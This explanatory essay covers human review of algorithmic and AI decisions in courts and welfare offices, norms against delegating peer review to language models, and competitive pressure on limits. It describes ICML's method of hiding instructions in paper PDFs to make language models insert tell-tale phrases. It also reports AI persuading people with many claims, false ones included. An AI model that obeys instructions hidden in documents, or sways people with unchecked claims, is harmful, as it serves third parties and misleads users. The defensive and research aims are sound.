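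The study's estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably, even with hundreds of cases each, so it would be hard to let only those judges override the tool. The study also depends on the law giving bail judges a single aim, to release most people while minimising misconduct. At sentencing, where judges may weigh punishment against rehabilitation, a judge who departs from the tool's advice could be pursuing a legitimate aim that the tool leaves out.

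Judges sometimes have reasons to follow advice other than its quality. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in marginal cases. Albright suggests that they made mistakes less damaging to the judge, who could point to the recommendation if a released defendant committed a crime.

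Public pressure seems to have a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a competitive election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote and returned to their usual rate soon afterwards, while defendants' misconduct hardly changed. Making reviewers more answerable for bad outcomes may therefore make them more likely to follow the machine's advice without making them better at judging it.

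### Working with language models

Two large reviews of experiments, by the same team two years apart, suggest that newer technology has not removed the problem. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, mostly on older kinds of AI. On average, people and AI working together did worse than whichever of them was better alone. The combination did better than either alone on tasks where people were stronger than the AI, but worse than the AI alone where the AI was stronger.

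Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier review for generative AI, which includes language models, using 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier set. They measure differences in standard deviations, where 0.5 counts as a medium-sized effect. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53. But in experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The earlier review found a gap of 0.23.

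On these findings, a ministry's officials will probably do better work with an AI system than without one, but they may well make the results worse if they have to check a system that already outperforms them. Sign-off rules usually put officials in this checking role, although supporters of the rules often cite the benefits of giving officials AI help.

Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task. People also gained more from AI when it explained its answers. This seems to conflict with older studies that Green cites, in which explanations made people trust wrong answers more. Both could be true, since explanations may help on average but still do harm when the machine is wrong. The 2026 comparisons are exploratory and cannot establish that explanations or the division of labour caused the gains.

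The averages hide large differences between experiments, and only 171 of the 1,955 results include a test of the AI alone. The averages also measure overall performance, not how many machine errors people catch, so they don't provide values for c and w. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, while the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. The review is itself delegated work with light human oversight, which Vaccaro and colleagues more or less acknowledge when they call for larger independent audits.

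### When the adviser can argue back

A bail judge in 2016 received a score and a recommendation. But an official who uses a language model can ask it to justify its answer, and may be persuaded even when the answer is wrong.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how far AI systems and skilled human persuaders could change people's opinions. British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and could win bonuses, but AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. After coaching that let them practise against the AI, the debaters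 remained 4.1 points behind.

The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across people and machines, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Whether participants felt that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

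The participants were online volunteers discussing politics with systems instructed to persuade, not officials reviewing a file. An official who holds a claimant's bank statements can check a system's claims about them. A minister who asks an AI system whether to raise the savings ceiling is closer to the volunteers' position, because she has no file that settles the question. AI's influence fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but the minister would have signed the bill by then.

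The result suggests a precaution of limiting how much an AI adviser may write. An office could require one page with a few sourced claims and give officials time to check each one. The experiment did not test whether this improves decisions, and even the restricted AI was as persuasive as coached champions. A strict limit would also cut out useful evidence.

### What human-only decisions cost

Even if people are poor at checking machines, keeping machines out altogether does harm, and the bail studies give some idea of how much. If Kleinberg and colleagues are right, New York was jailing many people who would have come back to court, while releasing others who would not. This harmed the jailed defendants and their families, and the victims of crimes that better predictions might have prevented. Kleinberg and colleagues also estimated that an algorithm could improve these decisions while reducing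 racial disparities, so a rule that excludes it may preserve officials' bias.

Requiring human review also delays decisions. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2020 that about 110,000 people had died between 2008 and 2019 while waiting for a final decision on their disability benefit appeals. Many were gravely ill, and software would not have saved them, but some were presumably owed money that would have made their last months easier. Part of the delay came from collecting medical evidence and from the hearing process, so human decision-making does not account for all of it. Still, when a rule requires more human attention per claim, the same staff can decide fewer claims. An office that receives 1,000 claims a week and can decide only 950 will add 2,600 people to its backlog in a year.

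The people harmed in these ways seldom know it. A defendant whom a judge jails on a hunch cannot show that a machine would have released him. A claimant who waits four months cannot see the rule that caused the delay. The agency loses little in either case, and the people waiting are by definition those least able to wait.

These losses arise mainly where officials make many decisions. Critical social choices, such as whether to go to war, are few, and nobody has measured a gap in accuracy between humans and machines for them, so a government can reserve them for humans and lose far less than Kleinberg and colleagues estimated for bail. It would lose more if it extended the rule to every benefit claim.

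### Two benefits scandals

One reply is that governments have already tried automating benefits, with terrible results. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, compared welfare payments with tax records. The records showed only a person's annual earnings, so the software divided these by 26 and assumed that the person had earned the same amount every fortnight. If a woman earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year and lawfully claimed benefits while unemployed for the other half, the software would treat her as having earned 1,000 dollars a fortnight all year and calculate a debt she didn't owe.

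Officials had previously investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year, often by contacting employers. Under the scheme, the department sent about 20,000 letters a week, and recipients had to disprove the debts, sometimes with payslips that were years old. Tribunal members ruled several times that averaging could not prove a debt, but the department neither appealed these rulings nor applied them to anyone else. Human review therefore worked for people who contested their debts, while the scheme continued for everyone else.

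Human review did not prevent the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal. The tax authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents, some for minor paperwork errors, and demanded that they repay their benefits in full. From 2013 it selected applications for checking with a self-learning model that treated non-Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Officials reviewed the high-risk applications by hand, but according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), they received no information about why the model had selected each one. Families lost their homes and savings, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

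Robodebt supports requiring human review, since an official who phoned an employer would often have found the mistake. The Dutch case shows that review may achieve little, because officials who know only that a file is "high risk" tend to look for fraud in it and sometimes treat a missing signature as proof. The model was also only one cause of the harm. Human investigators targeted many of the families, and for years the country's highest administrative court upheld the rule that parents could lose the whole benefit over a small fault. A parliamentary ban on the model would have left that rule in place.

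In both countries, automation applied one bad assumption to many people, and an average error rate does not show the resulting harm. A system that gets a random 5% of claims wrong can have the same error rate as one that gets nearly every carer's claim wrong. The second is far worse, and it is harder for a reviewer to catch if she has come to regard refusing carers as normal.

### Blame without control

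When police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match, the companies that had produced the system and the police chief all blamed the officers. "It wasn't facial recognition that failed," the chief told *60 Minutes*. "What failed was a horrible investigation." The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Green agrees that the officers should have investigated better, but points out that the chief himself had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers had not chosen to buy the system or to use it in a largely Black city.

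The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". The operator of an automated system absorbs the blame to protect the institution and the manufacturer, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Sign-off rules can create such positions, because they guarantee that a named person approved every decision. Agencies can then praise a system for its accuracy and, when it fails, say that it only offered advice. Austria's employment service described its algorithm as objective and precise, and also as a mere "second opinion".

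Even a diligent reviewer may be unable to prevent the harm. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that the important choices come before review, when someone decides what a system should optimise and which data it may use. He imagines a city platform that gradually moves investment to prosperous neighbourhoods and police patrols to places with many recorded incidents, where the patrols then record more. An official could check each day's plan, find no error and approve it. Santoro uses the term "oversight fallacy" for attaching accountability to a system's results when the discretion lies in its design.

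Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, accept that responsibility can disappear in this way but deny that AI makes this inevitable. They call an arrangement that leaves nobody responsible an "ethics sink" and attribute each one to decisions about the technology and the institution. Civil servants have traditionally accepted limits on their discretion in exchange for little personal blame if they follow the rules. A sign-off requirement can break this bargain by making an official personally answerable for the machine's mistakes without giving her any more real control.

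Schmitz and Bryson want institutions to keep clear lines of human accountability and make sure that staff can verify whether a system is working correctly. Blame can then fairly depend on whether an official had the means to check. An official who ignored a claimant's medical letter on her desk should answer for that, but if she had only eight minutes for the claim and no access to the letter, whoever set up the job should answer instead.

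### Justifying a system before using it

Green wants agencies to justify a system before they adopt it, instead of relying on officials to catch its mistakes later. An agency would first have to show in writing that the decision should involve an algorithm at all. Some uses, such as police facial recognition, would be forbidden however accurate the algorithm was. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. It could let a trustworthy algorithm largely take over a decision that needs little discretion, but it should keep an untrustworthy one out of any decision that needs a lot. In cases between these, people would decide alone unless evidence showed that the algorithm improved their decisions.

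If the agency wanted officials to oversee the system, it would have to show that they can. Green suggests laboratory experiments, first with members of the public and then with the officials, and monitoring once the system is in use. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's case. His model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

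Under Green's proposal, officials in the benefits office would judge "reasonable efforts" without a machine recommendation unless trials showed that one helps. No one would have to treat a hurried signature as a judgement. The agency's leaders would also be accountable for their decision to adopt a system, not just for how individual officials used it.

One difficulty is that the agency that wants the system would run the experiments and write the report, and a council might approve it with as little scrutiny as an official gives a machine's recommendation. Vendors also update language models often, so evidence about one version may not apply to the next. Green's conclusion that people cannot oversee algorithms is also somewhat stronger than his evidence supports. That evidence includes an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the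 tool's errors. This exception still helps his practical case, because if review works in some offices and not in others, an agency should have to find out whether it works in its own.

### Designs that could make review work

The most promising change is to have the official decide before she sees the machine's answer, so that it cannot direct her attention. Green cites experiments in which this improved decisions. She may then stick to her first answer even after seeing the machine's, but a second official can settle cases where the two differ.

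Suppose, again for illustration, that an official working alone gets 10% of claims wrong, the system gets 5% wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 1,000 claims, both will be wrong about 5 and they will disagree about 140. If a second official settles 80% of the disagreements correctly, 28 of those will still be wrong, for a total of 33 errors, compared with 50 for the system alone. To improve on the system, she has to settle more than 95 of the 140 correctly, because always siding with the system would get 95 right. If the first official and the system both relied on the same faulty record, they would agree on more wrong answers, and the second official would not review them.

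This is why independent evidence matters. The judges who outperformed the bail tool did so with information it lacked. An official who sees only the data the system has already processed can improve on its advice only by reasoning better, which gets harder with each new model. If she can telephone the claimant, she may learn something the system didn't know, such as that the claimant's father cannot be left alone at night.

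A reviewer also needs time to disagree with the system. An official with sixty claims to review in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each. If disagreeing means writing a twenty-minute note, each note takes as long as reviewing two and a half claims. An office could remove this incentive to agree by requiring a note of the same length for agreeing, or by leaving disagreements out of her targets, though either change would slow the work down.

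An office can measure how good its reviewers are by giving them some claims to which it already knows the answer, much as airports project images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real bags. It can plant known errors among the system's recommendations to learn how many its officials catch (c in the formula), and have a panel redo a sample of their overrides to learn how many were mistaken (w). If the officials add more errors than they remove, the office would have to change their working conditions or admit that their signatures serve some purpose other than accuracy.

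## How norms against delegating to AI take hold or fail

An office can plant errors to test whether its officials can catch them, but in everyday work nobody else knows whether an official has read a file or approved it unread. Whether she reads it depends partly on whether she thinks her colleagues read theirs, and on what they would think of her if she didn't. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri based her theory of social norms on these two beliefs. According to *The Grammar of Society* (2006), a rule is a social norm in a group if enough members know it and each prefers to follow it provided she believes that most others follow it and think she should too, perhaps strongly enough to punish her if she doesn't.

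People follow a norm on the condition that others do too, which distinguishes it from a moral conviction. An official who reads every file because it is the norm will probably stop when her colleagues do, while one who is morally convinced she should read them will carry on.

People's behavior seems to depend more on what they expect others to do than on what they expect others to disapprove of. Bicchieri and Erte Xiao, in *Do the Right Thing* (2009), gave people money they could share with a stranger, and told them what earlier participants had done or had thought one should do. When the two messages conflicted, people tended to follow what others had done. A manager who praises careful reading may therefore achieve little if officials see their colleagues clearing files too quickly to have read them carefully.

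Norms can also collapse suddenly, as the sociologist Mark Granovetter explained in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Suppose an office has 100 officials. One will approve files unread whatever the others do, a second will do so if she sees one colleague doing it, a third if she sees two, and so on up to the last, who will do so only if all the others do. The first official sets off the second, the two of them set off the third, and eventually nobody reads the files. Now suppose the second official needs to see two colleagues instead of one. The first stays alone and the other 99 go on reading, even though a survey of attitudes would show almost no difference between the two offices.

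### Laws and fines

Some norms grow out of what people in a trade already do. A legislature or an employer can also impose a norm by backing a standard with law or organised sanctions. An imposed norm can become self-sustaining if it changes what people expect of one another. Bans on smoking in bars worked largely this way. Police rarely visit, but a customer who lights a cigarette now expects the people at the next table to object, partly because they can see it.

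Law can also displace a norm. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. They counted late parents for four weeks. Six centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels, under three dollars, per child for parents who were ten or more minutes late. Over the next few weeks, lateness at those centres rose to about twice its earlier level, and it stayed there after they dropped the fine in the seventeenth week. There was no such change at the other four centres, which never introduced a fine.

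Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. Parents may have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting until the fine turned her time into something they could buy. Or they may have been unsure what would happen to people who were often late, and learned from the fine that the worst outcome was a small charge. For a rule on AI, the first explanation implies that putting any price on violations can undermine the norm, while the second implies that only a low price does. A much larger fine would presumably have made parents punctual under either explanation.

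The experiment involved ten centres in one city, so it cannot show how often fines backfire. But it is a reason to worry about California's $500 penalty for employers who dismiss someone without the required human corroboration. A company that had been somewhat uneasy about such dismissals could start treating the $500 as the price of making them.

### Peer review as a test

Academic peer review offers better evidence on norms against delegating judgement to AI, because conferences have written such norms down and can count some of the breaches. Reviewers are researchers, usually unpaid, who judge whether a paper deserves publication. The stakes are much lower than in a critical social choice, since a rejected author can submit elsewhere. But a reviewer is in much the same position as the benefits official, because she works alone, has too many papers and could ask a chatbot to do the job.

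Three large machine-learning conferences, known as NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, have tried different rules:

- For 2025, NeurIPS forbade reviewers to share a submission with any language model, but let them use one to look up a concept or check their grammar.
- For 2026, ICLR allowed reviewers to use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the output.
- For 2026, ICML assigned each reviewer to one of two policies. Policy A prohibited language models altogether. Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to summarise the paper, assess its strengths and weaknesses or suggest questions for its authors.
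- For 2026, NeurIPS told reviewers not to use any language model except one that the conference supplied, and only on specified papers.

ICML chose two policies on LLM use in reviews because its reviewers disagreed. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2025) describes a survey in which about 40% of respondents strongly preferred a ban when reviewing and about 30% strongly preferred the permissive rule, Policy B. Only 74 of the 500 people contacted replied, so each figure could easily be off by ten points. Still, the organisers had good reason to doubt that a single rule would match what most reviewers thought proper. They let reviewers state a preference and did not assign the ban to anyone who strongly preferred Policy B.

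### How many reviews machines write

The most widely quoted estimate comes from Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI-generated text. It classified 21% of peer reviews at ICLR 2026 (15,899 reviews) as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. ICLR allowed disclosed AI use, so these figures do not measure how often reviewers broke the rules.

Detectors of this kind judge text by its style, which can lead to errors that are hard to correct. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, point out that someone whose natural style resembles a chatbot's would be falsely accused again and again. People's style also changes as they read more machine-written text, so old reviews are a poor benchmark for new ones. ICLR received 76,139 reviews, so even a detector that wrongly flagged only one human-written review in a thousand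 could flag up to 76 of them. Those false accusations would be serious for the reviewers, but they are far too few to explain a total of 15,899.

Detection results also depend on the software's settings. NeurIPS (2026) used Pangram's software to check submissions to its position paper track, whose authors had to write the text substantially themselves. The software divides a paper into passages and reports what share of them look AI-generated. With passages of 250 to 350 words, 42.7% of papers scored 90% or more, compared with 12.7% when passages were about 100 words. Shorter passages make it less likely that one AI-written sentence will cause a whole page to be counted as AI-generated, but they also miss more AI-written text. Of ten test papers written entirely by ChatGPT, only seven still scored 90% or more. The conference rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, based partly on these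 scores and partly on other evidence, such as authors' statements about their use of AI.

ICLR was more cautious with reviews. It ran two detectors and, according to its retrospective, told the senior researchers in charge of each paper when both flagged a review as entirely machine-written. They weighed this along with other signs of poor quality, and no penalty was automatic. This protects honest reviewers, but those who break the rule may go unpenalized.

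### How ICML caught its reviewers

ICML checked for LLM-written reviews without judging their style. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers drew two phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, then hid an instruction in the paper's PDF telling any language model to include both in its review. Human readers couldn't see the instruction, but if a reviewer uploaded the PDF and pasted in the model's answer, the phrases would usually appear. The chance of drawing any particular pair is below one in ten billion, so a human writer would almost never use both by accident. Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review under Policy A at 0.0001. A person also checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had only mentioned finding the hidden text.

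The method is much weaker at catching everyone who delegates. In the organisers' tests, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. Rao and colleagues tested an earlier version that planted a fake citation. It succeeded in 98.6% of reviews on average, and over 94% of the marks survived paraphrasing by another model. But no hidden phrase can expose a reviewer who reads a chatbot's opinion and writes it up in her own words, even though she has delegated just as much. The trick was also publicly known for nearly the whole review period.

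Even so, the organisers caught 506 reviewers, who had written 795 of the flagged reviews, about 1% of all reviews at the conference. All of them had agreed not to use a language model. ICML requires each submission to name one of its authors as a reviewer, and it rejected a paper if that author had broken the ban. It rejected 497 papers for this reason, around 2% of submissions, affecting 398 of the 506 reviewers. Their co-authors lost the papers too, which seems harsh but gives researchers a reason to care how their colleagues review.

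An anonymous survey after the reviews suggests that many more people broke the rules. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Dudík (2026) reports that 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one use it did not allow. The 1,486 respondents were fewer than a tenth of the conference's reviewers, so the true rates could be higher or lower. The 22.5% is also not directly comparable to the 1%, which is a share of all reviews, including those under Policy B. Still, most of the people who admitted a breach probably faced no consequence.

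The second figure should worry anyone designing a human sign-off rule more than the first. Like many such rules, Policy B tried to allow AI help while reserving judgement for people, and more than a third of respondents broke it. Some of them may only have asked for a summary, or used a chatbot without the required privacy settings. Policy B also had more reviewers who liked using AI, so the comparison doesn't prove that a partial ban is harder to keep than a total one. But a reviewer who already has the paper open in a chatbot can easily ask what is wrong with it.

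ICML also assigned some papers and reviewers to the two policies at random. According to Dudík, the choice of policy made almost no difference to scores, reviewers' confidence or final decisions, although reviews under Policy B were 5.5–7% longer. Many people broke the policies, which would have made the two groups more alike, so the experiment does not compare reviews written with AI to reviews written without it. The similar outcomes therefore may not mean that the ban protected nothing of value. The experiment also cannot show whether authors are entitled to a human judgement even when a machine would reach the same one.

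### Traps and trust

NeurIPS also adopted hidden instructions in 2026, and some reviewers objected. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, complained that the conference was treating its reviewers "as suspects" (The Transmitter, *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, 2026). He had found the hidden text after converting a PDF and at first rejected the paper because he thought its authors had planted the instruction to manipulate their reviews. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, told The Transmitter that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" for it and were tired of colleagues who pasted in machine-written reviews.

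Both could be right. In Bicchieri's terms, catching offenders reassures honest reviewers that most others comply, while a secret trap suggests that the organisers expect reviewers to break the rule. Neither Auer nor Shah measures how reviewers behave afterwards. Public estimates of AI use may also weaken the norm. A reviewer who reads that AI wrote a fifth of ICLR's reviews learns that the norm is weak, and Bicchieri and Xiao's experiment suggests that she will then be more inclined to break it.

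Reviewers also have to know what the rule is. The Transmitter reported that NeurIPS reviewers could still use chatbots for background research, which the 2025 rules allowed but the 2026 handbook appears to forbid.

ICLR has since tried an approach that depends less on catching people. Under its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*, a reviewer who uses a language model must also submit the original assessment she wrote herself and her exchanges with the model. This resembles the proposal that officials record their own views before seeing a machine's recommendation. A dishonest reviewer could have a chatbot write the "original" too, but a reviewer who turns to a chatbot because she is tired might no longer need it after writing her own assessment.

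### A community that chooses its technologies

The Amish, Christian communities in North America, have kept norms about technology for more than a century. Jameson Wetmore's *Amish Technology* (2007) argues that they ask what a device would do to their community rather than rejecting all technology, and that they also value how their choices set them apart from surrounding society.

Each church district, usually a few dozen families, has its own *Ordnung*, a largely unwritten set of rules on matters from clothing to machinery. Members review it twice a year and are expected to reach agreement before they take communion together. Sometimes a few people try a new device while the others watch what happens. The result is often a compromise. Many districts keep telephones out of the house but allow a shared one in a shed by the road, so that a family can call a vet without calls interrupting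 dinner. Members may ride in a car but not own one, because people who own cars can easily live, work and worship far from their neighbours.

A church leader first visits the offender and asks them to stop. Someone who refuses may have to confess before the congregation, and someone who persists can be excommunicated and shunned, which means that members, including relatives, will not eat at the same table with them. People who leave before baptism, which they choose as young adults, are not shunned, but they have to start again with only eight years of schooling behind them and few friends outside the community.

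The large majority of Amish children join the church, but leaving means giving up so much that joining doesn't simply show approval of the rules. Whether a group may put such pressure on its members is a separate question from how norms last. The Amish case does show that people can accept a technology in one place and refuse it in another, and revise the boundary for generations. But these norms depend on conditions that an office lacks. Anyone passing can see a car in the yard, but nobody can see an official ask a chatbot whether night-time care excuses a woman from night shifts.

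The political scientist Elinor Ostrom looked for such conditions in *Governing the Commons* (1990), a study of villages and associations that had managed shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems for long periods. The ones that lasted usually had clear membership and rules that suited local circumstances, and the people who had to obey the rules usually had a say in them. The users monitored one another, or paid monitors who answered to them. Penalties started small and rose with repeated or serious breaches, people could settle disputes cheaply, and the state let them run their own affairs. Large systems were built up from smaller ones.

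The Amish meet most of these conditions. ICML met some of them, since it consulted reviewers and let them state a preference, but it monitored them secretly, and a reviewer caught for the first time could have a paper rejected. Trust in reviews also differs somewhat from a shared pasture. Everyone who relies on reviews benefits from others' honesty, but thousands of reviewers who will never meet can't watch one another as herders do.

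Ostrom's evidence for small first penalties seems to conflict with the day-care study, in which a small fine led more parents to arrive late. This may be because her irrigators knew the person who fined them, expected a heavier penalty next time, and lost some standing with their neighbours, whereas the parents paid a flat charge to a business. A benefits office that wanted its officials to read files might do better to have colleagues go over a few approvals together each week than to dock officials' pay for each file they approved unread.

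### What people say they want

A norm is more likely to take hold if people already support it, and surveys give some idea of whether they do. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults whether AI should play a big role, a small role or no role in various activities. About six in ten wanted it to have none in decisions about how to govern the country, and 73% wanted it to have none in advising people about their faith in God. But about seven in ten accepted at least a small role in searching for fraud in benefit claims. Many Americans seem to distinguish between finding facts and making political choices, much as Schneier does.

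European survey results vary more, partly because the surveys asked different questions. In 2019, IE University in Spain found that 25% of Europeans were in favour of letting AI make important decisions about running their country. Its 2021 survey found about twice as much support, but it asked about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI with access to people's data. Someone who wanted fewer politicians could agree to that without wanting a machine to govern. In the same survey, support was about two thirds in Spain, more than double the British figure, so the European average describes few countries well.

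In an experiment with 572 people in Germany, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020) described different ways of setting the EU's budget. Participants rated decisions by AI alone as less legitimate than decisions by politicians. When AI made suggestions and politicians decided, participants thought the process and its results were about as legitimate as when politicians decided without AI, but they felt that citizens had less of a say. If this is typical, the public would object to AI replacing a minister but would largely accept a minister who approves whatever AI suggests, even though that arrangement most easily hides a transfer of real authority.

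The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, regularly surveys about a thousand people recruited online from some seventy countries. Its respondents have tended to trust AI chatbots more than elected representatives and more than the companies that make the chatbots. This is consistent with Pew's result, since people can trust a chatbot's answers without wanting it to govern. People who join online panels may also be more comfortable with software than others in their countries.

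None of these answers predicts behavior very well. Before ICML 2026, Agarwal and colleagues asked reviewers who preferred the permissive policy how they would behave under a ban. They concluded that breaches would be "non-negligible, but not rampant", and warned that people might give the more respectable answer. More than a fifth of respondents later admitted breaking the ban, even though it applied only to people willing to accept it. Voters who tell Pew that AI should have no role in government have made no such commitment, and they have not had to work to a deadline without AI.

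Surveys can still help a norm take hold if people misjudge one another's views. In Saudi Arabia, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2020) found that most of the young married men they surveyed privately accepted women working outside the home but underestimated how many others did. Men who learned the true figure were more likely to sign their wives up for a job-matching service, and months later their wives were more likely to have applied for jobs. Benefits officials might misjudge one another in the same way. An office could ask them anonymously whether they think it acceptable to approve a file unread, and how many colleagues they think would agree. If most disapprove but think they are alone, publishing the answers could strengthen the norm at almost no cost. The office might instead find that most don't mind, and that its sign-off rule therefore has little support among the people who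 have to carry it out.

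## Whether limits survive competition between firms and states

A serious objection to institutional limits is that competition may eliminate the organisations that adopt them. An insurer whose staff assess every claim may lose customers to one whose software pays within seconds, and an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. Eventually, only the organisations that delegated decisions to AI would be left. Unlike the claim that machines decide better, this objection would still apply if everyone agreed that people ought to decide. It doesn't apply to a benefits office, which may be slow if it insists on human judgement but has no rival that can take its claimants away.

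### Two insurers

Suppose two insurers, A and B, can each either restrain themselves by keeping people in charge of claims or delegate claims to AI. The payoffs below are invented and include everything the insurers care about. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B restrains | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 10, 10 | 6, 14 |
| A delegates | 14, 6 | 8, 8 |

Firm A does better by delegating whatever firm B does. It gets 14 instead of 10 if B restrains itself, and 8 instead of 6 if B delegates. B is in the same position, so both delegate and get 8, although both would prefer the 10 they would get from mutual restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A public-spirited manager cannot escape it alone, because her firm gets only 6 if it restrains itself while the other delegates.

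A regulator can change the result by punishing delegation. If it catches a firm with probability p and imposes a penalty F, delegating costs the firm pF on average. A firm gains 4 by delegating alone, so the penalty deters it only if pF exceeds 4. A regulator that catches one violation in five needs a penalty above 20. If better AI raises the payoff from delegating alone from 14 to 30, the gain rises to 20, and the penalty must exceed 100 at the same rate of detection. A fixed fine, such as the $500 in California's law on automated dismissals, therefore deters less as the technology improves.

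States have no regulator above them, but they deal with each other repeatedly, which can also sustain restraint. Suppose each side holds back until the other delegates decisions to AI, then delegates in every later round. A side that breaks the arrangement gains 4 once, then gets 8 instead of 10 in each later round. If it values each round at a fraction d of the one before, those later losses total 2d/(1 − d), which is more than 4 if d is above two thirds. If the one-time gain is 20, d has to be above about 0.91. Patient rivals can therefore restrain one another without outside enforcement, but only if each can see what the other is doing. The threat of retaliation also fails if the first side to delegate wins so decisively that there are no later rounds.

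*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) calls for research on races between AI firms using models of this kind. In some existing models, a small share of participants who always cooperate can stabilise cooperation among the rest, depending on how strongly participants favour copying those who succeed. A firm that restrains itself alone might therefore do some good, but the models are highly simplified and do not show that it would survive long enough to do so.

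### Helmets and partial agreements

The economist Thomas Schelling examined larger groups in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). Most professional hockey players then played bareheaded, although they knew the danger, because a helmet could put a player at a slight disadvantage and make him look timid. Schelling cites a player who thought this was foolish but went without a helmet because the others did. The player expected that nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one. In 1979 the National Hockey League required helmets for new players and let veterans choose, and the last bareheaded player retired in 1997.

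A compulsory rule can give people something each of them wants but can't get by choosing alone. The league had two advantages over anyone trying to limit delegation to AI. Its referees could see whether a player was wearing a helmet, and its players had no comparable league to move to.

Schelling also asked how many people must take part before a partial agreement is worth having. Suppose there are eleven insurers. One that restrains gets 6, plus 0.4 for every other insurer that restrains, and one that delegates gets 8, plus 0.6 for every other insurer that restrains. As before, each gets 10 if all restrain and 8 if all delegate. If seven restrain, they get 8.4 each, slightly more than if all delegated, while the four outsiders get 12.2. If one of the seven leaves, the remaining six get 8 each and no longer gain from the agreement. A limit can therefore be worthwhile before everyone accepts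 it, but it is fragile when membership is near the minimum, and outsiders do better than members.

### Which game it is

The argument so far assumes that joint delegation is worth less than mutual restraint. Suppose it is worth 12 to each insurer instead of 8. Each firm still does better by delegating, whatever the other does, but competition now leads both to the better outcome, and an effective ban would leave each 2 worse off. Customers may also lose, through higher premiums and slower payments.

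People who disagree about limits disagree partly about how much joint delegation is worth. An economist who counts only output might value it at 12. Someone who accepts the same forecast, but thinks people lose something worth 4 when they stop governing themselves, would value it at 8. The value may also change over time. In Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual drift, joint delegation could be worth 12 in its early years and far less once people had lost their bargaining power. By then, a return to restraint might also be worth less than 10, because few people would still have the skills it requires.

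Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to keep oversight for commercial reasons, which implies a third game. Delegating alone might then be worth only 9, and a firm would restrain itself without being told to if its rival did. Evidence on the cost of errors can help show whether a market resembles this game, but not how much self-government is worth.

### Why limits may be stopgaps

Kulveit and colleagues want governments to require human oversight of critical decisions and to restrict AI systems' ownership of assets, among other measures, but they expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. Limits usually sacrifice some of the value that AI could produce, and the more they sacrifice, the more firms gain by evading them. In the example, this is the change from 14 to 30. Limits are also much less effective if some countries reject them. A country that limits AI alone is like the insurer that gets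 6, and the most powerful economies may end up being those whose people have the least influence.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe makes a more general argument in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Studies of a single invention often find people debating it, reshaping it and sometimes refusing it. Dafoe accepts that people have this freedom locally and for a time, but argues that economic and military competition constrains what happens on a larger scale. This answers part of Jedlička's complaint that *Gradual Disempowerment* treats technology as following its own logic. Dafoe's account doesn't require such a logic, because rivals punish societies that choose a less competitive path.

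MacInnes, Garfinkel and Dafoe apply similar reasoning to the internal structure of states in *Anarchy as Architect* (2024). According to Kulveit and colleagues, they argue that competition strongly influences how far states support human flourishing, and that a seemingly beneficial technology can leave people worse off if it makes unequal states more competitive. Automated armies and factories, for example, could favour states that offer their people little.

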